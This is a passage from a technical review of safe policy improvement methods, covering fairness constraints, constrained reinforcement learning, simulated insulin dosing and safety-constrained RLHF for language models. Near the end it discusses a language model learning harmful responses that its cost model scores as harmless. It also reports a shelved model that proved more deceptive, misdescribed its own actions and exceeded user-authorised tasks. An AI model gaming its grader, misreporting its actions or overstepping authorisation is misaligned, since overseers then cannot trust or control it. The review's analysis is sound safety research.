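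RobinHood's average gap was also above the limit in 5 of the 15 combinations, which is surprising for a method that should rarely fail. Guo and colleagues describe RobinHood's confidence bound as part of the search and mention neither a final test nor any refusals. If they left out the final test, the figures are for RobinHood's candidates, not for what the complete algorithm would return.

The drug data support the same conclusion. RobinHood earns a reward of 0.137, less than the 0.25 earned by choosing randomly among the four actions. The data set has only 1,876 people. Even if the entire training set were used for the test, importance sampling would leave a margin of about 12 points on the gap for a policy with a reward of 0.5, so the test could not show that such a policy meets a limit of 3 points. When the search finds no policy likely to pass, it looks for the smallest bound instead,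 which favours policies that rarely earn a reward because their margins are smaller. The complete procedure should return "No Solution Found" here and keep the old policy, which is better than adopting one that does worse than chance.

The reminder data are much larger, with 320,120 records. Under the old timing, 73% of women and 69% of men collected their medicine. Optimising without a constraint raised these rates to 80% and 73%, which widened the gap from 4 points to 7. GC-PG raised them to 79% and 75%, which kept the gap at 4 points. The old system sent each message as soon as the medicine was ready, and Guo and colleagues treat this timing as random. If patients whose prescriptions are ready in the evening differ from other patients, the estimates are biased.

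A user could add a held-out test to GC-PG. Thomas and colleagues suggested this for Fairlearn, with a safety test accepting or rejecting its classifiers. However, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has trained. If GC-PG's policy failed, the test would offer no way to adjust it. The test would also still need a lot of data. With 12 equally likely sending times and 100,000 held-out patients, half of them women, plain importance sampling leaves a margin of about 3 points, as large as the improvement from 7 points to 4. A good doubly robust estimate would roughly halve that margin.

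Guo and colleagues also tried three education groups on the drug data, correcting only the pair with the largest gap at each step. With a limit of 0.07 and a random old policy, the largest gap fell from 0.102 to 0.055. They also warn that if a multiplier grows large enough, the better-off group's rewards get a negative weight, and the program starts to make that group worse off to narrow the gap.

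### Fair actions and fair outcomes

In *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) distinguish fairness in decisions from fairness in outcomes. Action fairness requires the decision to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, which is demographic parity applied to actions. Value fairness concerns each group's average outcome under the policy and has two versions. Envy-freeness limits the gap between the groups' average outcomes, as Guo and colleagues do. Max-min fairness maximises the average outcome of the worst-off group.

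Leaving a sensitive attribute such as gender out of the data does not produce action fairness, because other features can reveal it. Frauen and colleagues therefore train one neural network to summarise each person's features and another to predict the attribute from the summary. The first network learns to keep information that predicts the outcome while making the second network's predictions useless. A policy based on the summary can then depend very little on the attribute. For value fairness, their method either penalises the gap between the two groups' outcomes or maximises the lower of the two.

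They tested this on 3,000 simulated lending records. The table shows the program's average outcomes with direct modelling and those of the best possible unrestricted policy.

| Policy | Overall | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness only | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Action fairness and envy-free penalty | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
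| Action fairness and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Under action fairness alone, the worse-off group lost almost all of its outcome, while the other group's outcome did not change. The groups needed different decisions, and a policy that had to treat them alike suited the larger group. Adding max-min fairness restored the worse-off group's outcome, but only by halving the better-off group's. The worse-off group got 0.73 under the max-min policy and 0.74 under the unrestricted one, although Frauen and colleagues write that the max-min policy gives it more. The max-min policy could not have beaten the unrestricted one, since they prove that an unrestricted optimum already satisfies max-min fairness when the policy may use the sensitive attribute. Such a policy can choose the best action for each group separately.

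They also used data from a 2008 experiment in which Oregon offered free health insurance to about 30,000 low-income adults. They aimed to assign insurance in a way that reduced medical costs without discriminating by gender. Action fairness cut the correlation between gender and the policy's decisions from 0.129 to 0.015, but it also lowered the overall value slightly, from 0.137 to 0.130. The envy-free penalty left the gap between women and men unchanged at 0.067, so the chosen weight of 0.3 was evidently too low. Max-min fairness reduced the gap to 0.057, a change no larger than the variation between runs.

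Frauen and colleagues prove bounds on how far the estimated values can be from the true ones, for all policies in the class at once. For max-min fairness, the bound widens at least in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population, so if that group makes up 20%, the bound is at least five times as wide as the bound on the overall value. The program does not use these bounds to reject a policy.

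Value fairness also depends on whose benefit the outcome measures. In their lending example, Frauen and colleagues define the outcome as the lender's profit. Envy-freeness would then require the lender to earn about the same from each group, which it could do by charging one group more. To protect the applicants, the lender would have to record an outcome that matters to them, such as whether they got a loan they could repay.

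## Safety constraints in sequential decisions

When a policy makes a series of decisions, harm can build up over an episode. For example, a lender that reviews each customer's credit limit every month may raise a limit without causing harm that month, but still push the customer into arrears a year later. The constraint therefore has to cover the total harm over an episode. The lender can cap that total at a fixed number or set the cap relative to the total under its current policy.

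### Two kinds of limit

A relative limit requires the new policy to do no more harm than the current one. With h for the harm in an episode,

g(π) = E[h under the new policy π] − E[h under the current policy].

The lender doesn't have to decide how many arrears are acceptable. If the current policy produced the records, their unweighted average estimates the second term. The current policy always satisfies this constraint, so the lender still meets it when the program makes no change.

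For a fixed limit, researchers usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states s, actions a, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward r and a cost c for every step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count less. The task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The limit d applies to an average over episodes, so it does not forbid any particular harm. Suppose a default costs 10, γ is 0.9 and d is 1.5. A default after five months is discounted to 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the policy can cause such a default in about a quarter of episodes and still meet the limit.

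A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has no solution if every policy exceeds the limit d. Many methods assume Slater's condition, which means that at least one policy stays strictly below d.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas and colleagues (2015) combined the candidate search and held-out test with a relative limit on the score. The new policy's lower bound had to reach an estimate of the initial policy's return. They compared three bounds at δ = 0.05. The clipped bound for importance-weighted returns is the only one free of approximations. The other two are the t bound and a bootstrap bound, which redraws the episodes 2,000 times to estimate how much their average varies.

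When episodes are few, the program can guard against overfitting by restricting the search to mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀,

α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s).

The algorithm chooses the mixing weight α by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the candidate data and checking the result on the rest. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The importance weight for that step then stays between 0.5 and 1.75, which slows the growth of the variance over long episodes.

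The experiments tested the method on three tasks. The first was a gridworld, in which an agent crosses a 4×4 grid from one corner to the opposite one, loses a point for every move and has at most ten moves. The second was mountain car, and the third was choosing advertisements for website visitors, based on data from a large company.

The three bounds needed different amounts of data on the mountain car task. The clipped bound never allowed a new policy with 50 episodes, but it produced improvements with 900, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation. The t bound needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 episodes, all three led to an optimal policy.

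Thomas and colleagues also ran the program repeatedly, using the best policy accepted so far to collect each new batch of episodes. After 200 episodes of mountain car, the average return with the t and bootstrap bounds was between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single run on 200 episodes. A better policy visits the situations that matter for evaluating even better policies. However, the repeated version reuses old test episodes, which weakens its guarantee after the first policy change.

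In the repeated runs, the program never accepted a policy below the floor in the gridworld or in marketing, and its error rate in mountain car was under 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%. But the marketing result comes from only ten runs of each version of the method. A method that made errors in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten runs without one about 6% of the time.

### Insulin doses for simulated patients

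People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues tried to improve the formula that a dose calculator uses:

dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

Blood sugar is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with a target of 108. CF and CR are set for each patient. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, a patient with a reading of 158 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrates injects (158 − 108)/12.5 + 60/10 = 10 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 11 units. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, a CR near 10 was close to ideal, whereas a CR of 8.5 with a CF of 10 caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

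The patient came from a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. One day was one episode, with three meals of random size at random times. The score penalised the squared distance of blood sugar from 108 mg/dL at every minute, and a shortfall counted twice as much as an excess. The harm, which the paper calls the prevalence of low blood sugar, was the part of this penalty that came from readings below 108. The constraint, with δ = 0.05, was that the new policy must not cause more harm to this particular patient than the old one.

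The initial policy drew CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15 at random each day. The program could replace this range with one of 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. The policy's only random choice is the day's pair of settings, so each day needs one probability ratio instead of a product over all its doses, which avoids the usual problem with long sequences. The ratio is 4 for a day whose settings fall inside the smaller range and 0 for any other day. The program keeps only the days inside the range and rescales their weights to 1, so its basic estimate is the average over those days. Of the 180 days of records, about 45 fall inside each range.

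With only 27 candidates, the program did not need held-out data. It tested them all on the same records and divided δ by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the estimate of the initial policy's harm. Each t bound then has an error probability of about 0.18%, which with 45 days requires a margin of about 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.7. The program chose the range with the highest estimated score among those that passed.

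The experiment also used a second simulated patient as a control variate. The best settings for this patient would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the actual subject, but the model still helped reduce variance.

They ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from 5 days to a year, and compared the program with an unconstrained version that always returned the range with the highest estimated score. The unconstrained version often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, even though its score penalised low blood sugar heavily. With 30 days of records, it had only seven or eight days for each range, so which of the 27 ranges scored highest could depend on chance, and a heavier penalty would not change that.

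The constrained program did not increase low blood sugar in any trial. It sometimes returned an improved policy with one month of data, often did from about 75 days, and always did by roughly 180 days, which the paper describes as five months. Every policy it returned also scored higher than the initial one. The unconstrained version also took about 75 days to become safe in at least 95% of trials, so the safety test caused little delay. Seeing no failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the failure rate was below 1.5% for this patient. Without the control variate, some trials failed, but the rate was still well under 5%.

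Time spent with high blood sugar (180 mg/dL or more) rose slightly, which the constraint allowed. Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with other definitions of harm, using 32 trials for each.

| The new policy must not | Result for the same patient |
|---|---|
| Increase time at or below 70 mg/dL | Improved policies, but only with more data |
| Increase time at or above 180 mg/dL | "No Solution Found" in every trial |
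| Lower the overall score | Improved policies, within the 5% error limit |

The refusals in the second row were correct, because each of the 27 ranges either increased high blood sugar or lowered the score. The first row needed more data because the patient's blood sugar was below 70 for only about 1% of the day, so most minutes provided no information. When it started from a much worse range of settings, the program reduced both high and low blood sugar.

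They also ran all four constraints on the simulator's ten adult patients and report failure rates well below 5% in every case. Each combination had only 32 trials, so this is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Even a combination with no failures could have a true failure rate of almost 9%.

### What the simulator cannot show

A simulator lets researchers replay the same patient 200 times and then measure the true harm of each returned policy over another 500 days, which would be impossible with a real person. But the result only shows that the statistics work when every day follows the simulator's rules. A real patient exercises, falls ill and gains or loses weight, and each of these can change the effect of a dose, so records from March may not reliably predict a dose's effect in May.

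Thomas and colleagues say that neither program is meant for direct clinical use. They would want further simulations that include physical activity and a more accurate delay between an injection and the measured change in blood sugar. A modern calculator would also account for insulin still active from earlier doses, which theirs did not.

The experiment also provides little evidence on how a patient could safely produce the data. The program can only learn if the settings vary from day to day, and the initial range included dangerous ones. The guarantee applies to the policy the program produces, so it doesn't protect the patient during the months of data collection. The researchers chose the initial range after mapping the patient's response with thousands of simulated days, a map that a doctor would not have.

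### Teamwork with unknown partners

Testing every candidate on a short list also works when other agents affect the outcome. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that shares the floor with robots from other makers. Some of these slow down to avoid crashes, and others drive recklessly. The operator controls only the one robot and must use records of past shifts to pick its policy from a list.

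The program requires a list of possible partner types. It uses part of the records to estimate which type each partner most resembles and how the environment responds to joint actions. It uses the resulting model in a doubly robust estimate and computes a bound for each candidate policy on the remaining records, with δ divided by the number of candidates. Because the agent's own action probabilities are known, assigning a partner the wrong type adds noise to the estimate but no bias. This holds only if the partners behave as they did in the records and do not react to the change of policy.

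The researchers tested it on three games:

| Game | Setting | Constraint | Episodes per data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | 3 agents advance along 10 states only if they all choose the same action | Minimum level of agreement | 20 to 2,000 |
| Blackjack for two | Partners draw a card only if both want one; 8,192 state-action pairs | Minimum level of agreement | 10 to 10,000 |
| Level-based foraging | 2 players combine their strength to collect food; over 31,000 state-action pairs | Minimum return | 10 to 10,000 |

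In Chain World, a baseline that picked the candidate with the best estimated return, without checking the constraint, broke the constraint in 10% to 25% of runs. The constrained program never broke it and, with the t bound, returned a policy in about a quarter of runs with 20 episodes. In blackjack, it needed about 5,000 episodes to start returning policies, and with very small data sets the t bound occasionally accepted a policy that broke the constraint. A version that used per-decision importance sampling instead of the doubly robust estimate returned no policies in blackjack.

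In the foraging game, the constrained program again made no errors. With 10,000 episodes and the t bound, it returned a policy about 75% of the time. But from 5,000 episodes, the baseline also made no errors and always returned a policy. Because the constraint was on the return itself, a program that estimated returns accurately satisfied it automatically. The test is more useful in the other two games, where a high return and good coordination can conflict.

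The partners in these experiments always followed one of the policies on the list, and the researchers set each threshold by hand. The paper also prints the t margin with the standard deviation under the square root, which makes the margin too small whenever the standard deviation is above 1. If the code uses the same formula, the results for the t bound are less reliable than those for the Bernstein bound. The Bernstein bound gave similar results but needed more data.

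### Staying near the old policy where data are thin

A short list is only useful if someone already has good candidates. In 2019, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which lets the program build a new policy freely but copy the old one wherever there are too few records to judge a change.

The program counts how often each action occurs in each state. If an action has fewer than N records in a state, the new policy must take it exactly as often as the old one did. The program gives the remaining probability to the action with the best estimated outcome among those with at least N records. Suppose the lender has 400 records of customers in the same state, sets N to 50, and estimates that leaving the limit alone is better than cutting it. If fewer than 50 of those records are cuts, the new policy must still cut the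 limit as often as the old one did, despite that estimate.

| Action | Old probability | Records | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Leave it alone | 0.7 | 280 | 0.9 |
| Cut it | 0.2 | 80 | 0 |

Raising the limit may look best in its 40 records, but the program does not use that estimate because it could easily be due to chance. The 2015 mixture uses α to limit changes equally across the whole policy, whereas SPIBB limits them only where there is too little data.

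The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls below the old policy's by at most a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and grows with the number of states and the length of the task. It needs no held-out test and always returns a policy, though with little data it may return the old one.

The method suits problems with few states because it needs enough records of each combination of state and action. If the lender describes customers by ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 states and, with three actions, 3,072 combinations. Even if the records were spread evenly, 50 of each combination would take 153,600 decisions. If a state includes the customer's exact income, hardly any state occurs twice, and the program copies the old policy everywhere. Grouping incomes into bands gives each state more records, but the guarantee then depends on customers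 in the same band behaving alike.

SPIBB's guarantee covers only the score, so Thomas and colleagues class it among methods that recognise a single kind of harm. Satija and colleagues extended the approach to several objectives in 2021. According to Zorzi and colleagues, the extended algorithm works in a CMDP and gives a statistical guarantee that the new policy does at least as well as the old one on each objective. The lender could then require that profit does not fall and defaults do not rise, without deciding how much weight to give each.

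### Staying safe while still learning

All the methods so far learn from data that has already been collected, and their guarantees apply only once they return a policy. A robot that learns while it works needs every policy it tries to be safe. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) addresses this with meta-learning, in which a program practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one faster. The program practises in a simulator, where breaking a safety constraint does no harm.

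During practice, the program collects a set of representative tasks and finds a nearly optimal policy for each. It also finds one cautious policy that meets the cost limit in all of them. On the real task, it proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the candidate policy with the highest reward in practice.
2. It runs the cautious policy and checks whether the rewards and costs match what it would expect if the real task resembled the candidate's practice task.
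3. If they match, it mixes in the candidate with a small probability α, checks again and raises α step by step towards 1.
4. If they stop matching, it discards the candidate and starts again with the next one.

The further the cautious policy's average cost is below the limit, the faster α can rise. Suppose the limit is 1.5, the cautious policy costs 0.5 on average and the candidate could cost up to 10.5. With α = 0.1, the average cost is at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 1.5, so the mixture meets the limit even in the worst case. The program draws one of the two policies at the start of each episode and keeps to it throughout. The guarantee covers only the average cost, as in any CMDP of this form, so the one episode in ten that runs the unproven candidate may cost far more than 1.5.

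Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the program uses meets the limit. The amount of real experience the program needs grows with C, the number of representative tasks that cover nearly all the tasks it could face. For the best comparable method without practice, the amount grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better than the program in the worst case.

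The probability in the theorem is 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, which guarantees nothing at δ = 0.05 because 26δ alone exceeds 1. To reach 95% with C = 10, δ must be about 0.001. The practice phase then starts by sampling ln²(δ)/δ² tasks, or about 48 million, so the formal guarantee is practical only with a simulator that takes very little compute.

The experiment used a 7×7 gridworld in which the agent must reach a goal while limiting its visits to unsafe cells. Each visit had a cost of 10, the discount factor γ was 0.9, and the cost limit was 1.5. The tasks differed only in how often random noise changed the agent's moves. The best route was a shortcut between the unsafe cells when this noise was low and a path along the edge of the grid when it was high. On ten test tasks, the new method and three existing ones all stayed within the limit. The new method lost about half as much reward while learning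 as the best of the others.

The cautious policy was easy to find in the gridworld because a policy that is safe at the highest noise level is also safe at every lower one. When a robot faces different obstacles in each task, the tasks have no such ordering. The method also assumes that some policy is safe in every task, and that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

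## Fine-tuning language models under a tested limit on harm

A language model also takes a sequence of actions, because it generates a response piece by piece. Developers usually judge only the finished response, so researchers treat the whole response as a single action. The policy then maps a prompt x to probabilities of responses y. Estimating the policy's harm doesn't require importance weights, because a developer can run a new model on recorded prompts and examine its responses. But training produces far more responses than people can read, so a second model has to score how harmful each one is.

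### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model r learns to give the preferred response a higher number. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

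If y₁ scores 2 points more than y₂, about 88% of people should prefer y₁. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

A single reward mixes qualities that can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had raters rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model C. The labels train C to score unsafe responses above 0 and safe ones below 0.

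Dai and colleagues wanted every possible response to have a harm score of at most 0. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead, using a Lagrange multiplier that works like the lender's changing penalty for wrongful refusals. After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of responses that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

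Safe RLHF does not test the harm limit on held-out data or state a probability of exceeding it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that multiplier methods typically guarantee a bound on only the average violation, and that individual versions of the policy exceed the limit.

### Adding a held-out test

In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues added the test. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), uses the constraint function

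g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where τ is the highest acceptable average cost, 0 or lower. On the candidate prompts, the program trains the language model for reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost at or below τ. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t bound on their average cost decides whether the program returns the model.

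The pessimistic estimate is the average cost plus K(δ) standard deviations, where

K(δ) = 4 t / √B + 2 t′ / √m.

B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of held-out prompts, and t and t′ are the Student multipliers for samples of those sizes. The factor of 2 doubles the margin of the upcoming test, as in the lender's search, and the other term allows for noise in a small batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose both constants because they worked well in practice.

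Most of K comes from the batch term. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 held-out prompts and a batch of 128 responses (32 on each of four processors), the batch term is about 0.46 and the other term is about 0.04, so K is about 0.5. The margin in the final test is only 0.02 standard deviations. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and τ is 0, training pushes the average cost down to −5, while the test would accept any average below about −0.2. If B counts only the 32 responses on one processor, K is almost 1 and the gap between these two values is twice as large.

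### The policy update

HC-RLHF changes the language model with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes responses with high scores more likely. Each response's score is its reward, including the penalty for drift, minus

λ × [C + K (C² − 2μC) / (2s)],

where λ is the multiplier, C is the response's cost, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs. Each processor stores its last 256 costs, and the program pools them to estimate μ and s. To reduce noise, the model writes two responses per prompt, and the program compares each one's score with the other's.

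The term with K raises the penalty for costs far from the mean. With μ = −5, s = 10, K = 0.5 and λ = 1, a response with a cost of 15 scores 30 points below a response with average cost and the same reward, instead of the 20 points that a plain multiplier would subtract. A response with a cost of −15 gains 7.5 points instead of 10. Below −25, reducing the cost further lowers the score because it widens the spread of costs.

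### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tuned the open models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 prompts resampled for each run. They then measured each returned model's average cost on a large separate set of prompts, and none exceeded the limit.

Thirty independent runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, only just under the permitted 10%. Resampled runs share many prompts, so they provide less evidence than independent runs would. Every candidate passed the test, probably because of the large margin in training, so the results would have been the same without the test. To find out whether it catches unsafe models, the researchers would have had to test candidates slightly above the limit and count how many passed.

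In another experiment, they compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B at five cost limits, with one run each.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF within the limit | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF within the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Safe RLHF is trained to meet the limit itself, so one would expect some runs to end slightly above it, and the wider margin in HC-RLHF should prevent this. But the paper does not make clear whether the researchers retrained Safe RLHF for each limit. If they trained it only for a limit of 0, its failures at −9 and −12 are unsurprising.

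They also had another language model compare the two methods' responses. The main text calls this judge GPT-4, but the appendix specifies the smaller GPT-4o mini. The first four rows below use 100 test prompts, and the last two use prompts about eight kinds of harm.

| Tuned model and question | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
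| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The advantage in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance, since two equally helpful models would show a gap as large as 55 to 30 in only about 1% of samples. The evidence that HC-RLHF is less harmful is weaker, because two equally harmless models would show a gap as large as 46 to 29 in about 6% of samples.

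HC-RLHF was more helpful despite its stricter limit. For Qwen2.5-3B, when both models' responses counted as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 92% of cases. This is odd because tightening a constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training algorithm. Safe RLHF normally uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, while HC-RLHF uses REINFORCE. Separating the two effects would require training both methods with the same algorithm.

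### The limit in the printed test

The algorithm printed in the HC-RLHF paper contains a mistake. The constraint function g is the average cost minus τ, but the test bounds the average cost without subtracting τ and accepts the model if that bound is at most 0. The same mistake appears in the proof, which treats each held-out cost as an unbiased estimate of g.

With τ = 0 the two versions agree, so the 30 runs are unaffected. If the user sets a limit of τ = −12, the printed test would still accept a model with an average cost of −2. Because τ is never positive, the mistake can only make the test too lenient. Subtracting τ from each held-out cost corrects this. The results at the five limits should still be valid, because the researchers checked the models against the correct definition of g on separate data.

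### A learned model as the judge of harm

Even the corrected test bounds only the average cost that the cost model assigns. Training rewards any response with a low assigned cost, including a harmful one that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. If the language model learns to write such responses, it will also write them for the held-out prompts, and the same cost model will again score them as harmless. Testing on new prompts therefore protects against luck in the choice of prompts but not against errors in the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues describe this problem for reward models, whose scores can keep rising while the actual quality of the responses falls.

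Cost models make many errors. Dai and colleagues' models agreed with the raters' safe and unsafe labels in 85% to 96% of test cases, depending on the training round. The labels are also uncertain, because the raters agreed with one another on safety only about two thirds of the time.

Another problem with HC-RLHF is that it trains the cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to set 0 as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged but could make a model that passes the test fail it. A limit of 0 therefore has no definite meaning in HC-RLHF.

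A later experiment by the same group suggests how lenient such a limit can be. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report that their starting model had an average cost of about 0 before any safety training, even though their cost model classified 45% of its responses as unsafe.

A developer could have people label a random sample of the candidate's held-out responses. If they found no harm in 300 responses, the developer could be 95% confident that such raters would consider fewer than 1% of responses harmful. The HC-RLHF paper reports no human ratings of its final models, whereas the fall from 53% to 2.45% in Safe RLHF comes from human labels. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents a different approach, POSTPI, which uses human preference data to give high-confidence guarantees on a policy's performance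 when the true reward function is unknown.

### Average cost and severe harm

A model's average cost can be low even if some of its responses are very harmful. Suppose its responses have a cost of −10 nine times out of ten and +20 one time in ten. The average cost is −7 and the standard deviation is 9, so with 4,000 held-out prompts the upper bound is about −6.8. The model passes a test with τ = 0, although one response in ten is well inside the unsafe range. It would also satisfy the pessimistic constraint in training, since −7 + 0.5 × 9 = −2.5.

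Simulated navigation robots show the same effect. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), one method kept the average cost per episode at 19, under a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 139. For language models, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports a mean harm score and a second score that appears to measure the most harmful responses. Safety training lowered one model's mean from 0.430 to 0.350, while the second score rose from 0.707 to 0.738.

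The Seldonian framework lets a developer constrain measures other than average cost, such as the share of responses with a cost above 0. To limit that share to 1%, the developer would define g as the share minus 1%. With 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, an exact test would accept a model with up to 31 such responses. This constraint would still count a mild insult the same as instructions for a weapon, so severe harms would need a separate, much lower limit, which would take far more prompts to test.

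*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. The method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of the new model's responses and compares them with those of the starting model, the cheapest with the cheapest and so on up to the most costly. It adds up the improvements and requires

∫ w(q) × max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where q runs from 0 to 1, Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the costs at position q in the two sorted lists, and w(q) sets how much each position matters. With equal weights and κ = 10, the value in the experiments, the constraint does not exclude what it is meant to prevent. If costs fall by 20 in the lower nine tenths and rise by 50 in the top tenth, the improvements add up to 18 and the model meets the constraint. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if no part of the distribution gets worse, and reports that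 such worsening typically shrinks towards zero during training. Putting all the weight on the most costly responses avoids the problem more directly.

The version of RAD that weights the worst responses more heavily did best in the experiments. The cost model classified 97% of its responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its most costly responses were less harmful, which is the trade-off it was designed to make. Two other versions scored below Safe RLHF, at 92% (the one with equal weights) and 88%, although the paper says that RAD models consistently produced more safe responses. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o mini judged the best version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%. RAD enforces its constraint with a multiplier during training and gives the user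 no failure probability.

### Methods that leave the model unchanged

No independent replication of HC-RLHF seems to have appeared by October 2026, and RAD's experiments compare it with Safe RLHF, not with HC-RLHF. The HC-RLHF group has also worked on an approach that takes less compute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest r − λC.

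The program only has to find λ. In theory, the best policy for a given λ multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp((r − λC)/β), where β sets how far the policy may move from the original. This policy's average cost never rises as λ increases, so the program can estimate the average cost on a small set of prompts and repeatedly halve the range of λ values until it finds the one that meets the limit. This takes far less computation than retraining, and a developer can change the limit without retraining.

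The paper proves that a finite sample can estimate λ accurately, but it describes the limit on cost as a soft constraint. A developer who wanted a tested limit could run the whole system, including the choice among responses, on held-out prompts and apply the same test as HC-RLHF. If the system failed, the developer could easily raise λ, but testing the new version would require fresh held-out prompts or a correction for repeated testing.

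*Conformal Policy Control* also avoids rejecting an unsafe model outright, by filtering its outputs. It uses rejection sampling, which discards some proposed outputs and draws new ones, to keep the expected risk within the user's limit. The developer can then use a model that a Seldonian test would reject, although the filtering restricts what the model does.

### How developers decide on a release

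AI companies also test candidate models and sometimes decide not to release them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

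The decision resembles "No Solution Found", because a candidate failed its tests and the company kept its existing models. But the public accounts do not give a constraint function, numerical limit, number of test cases or δ. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not name the evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model was from passing, or how likely an equally unsafe model would be to pass by chance.

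Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between this persistence and a lower risk of unauthorised actions. With a Seldonian constraint, OpenAI would set the limit on unauthorised actions before the search, and no gain in persistence could compensate for exceeding it.

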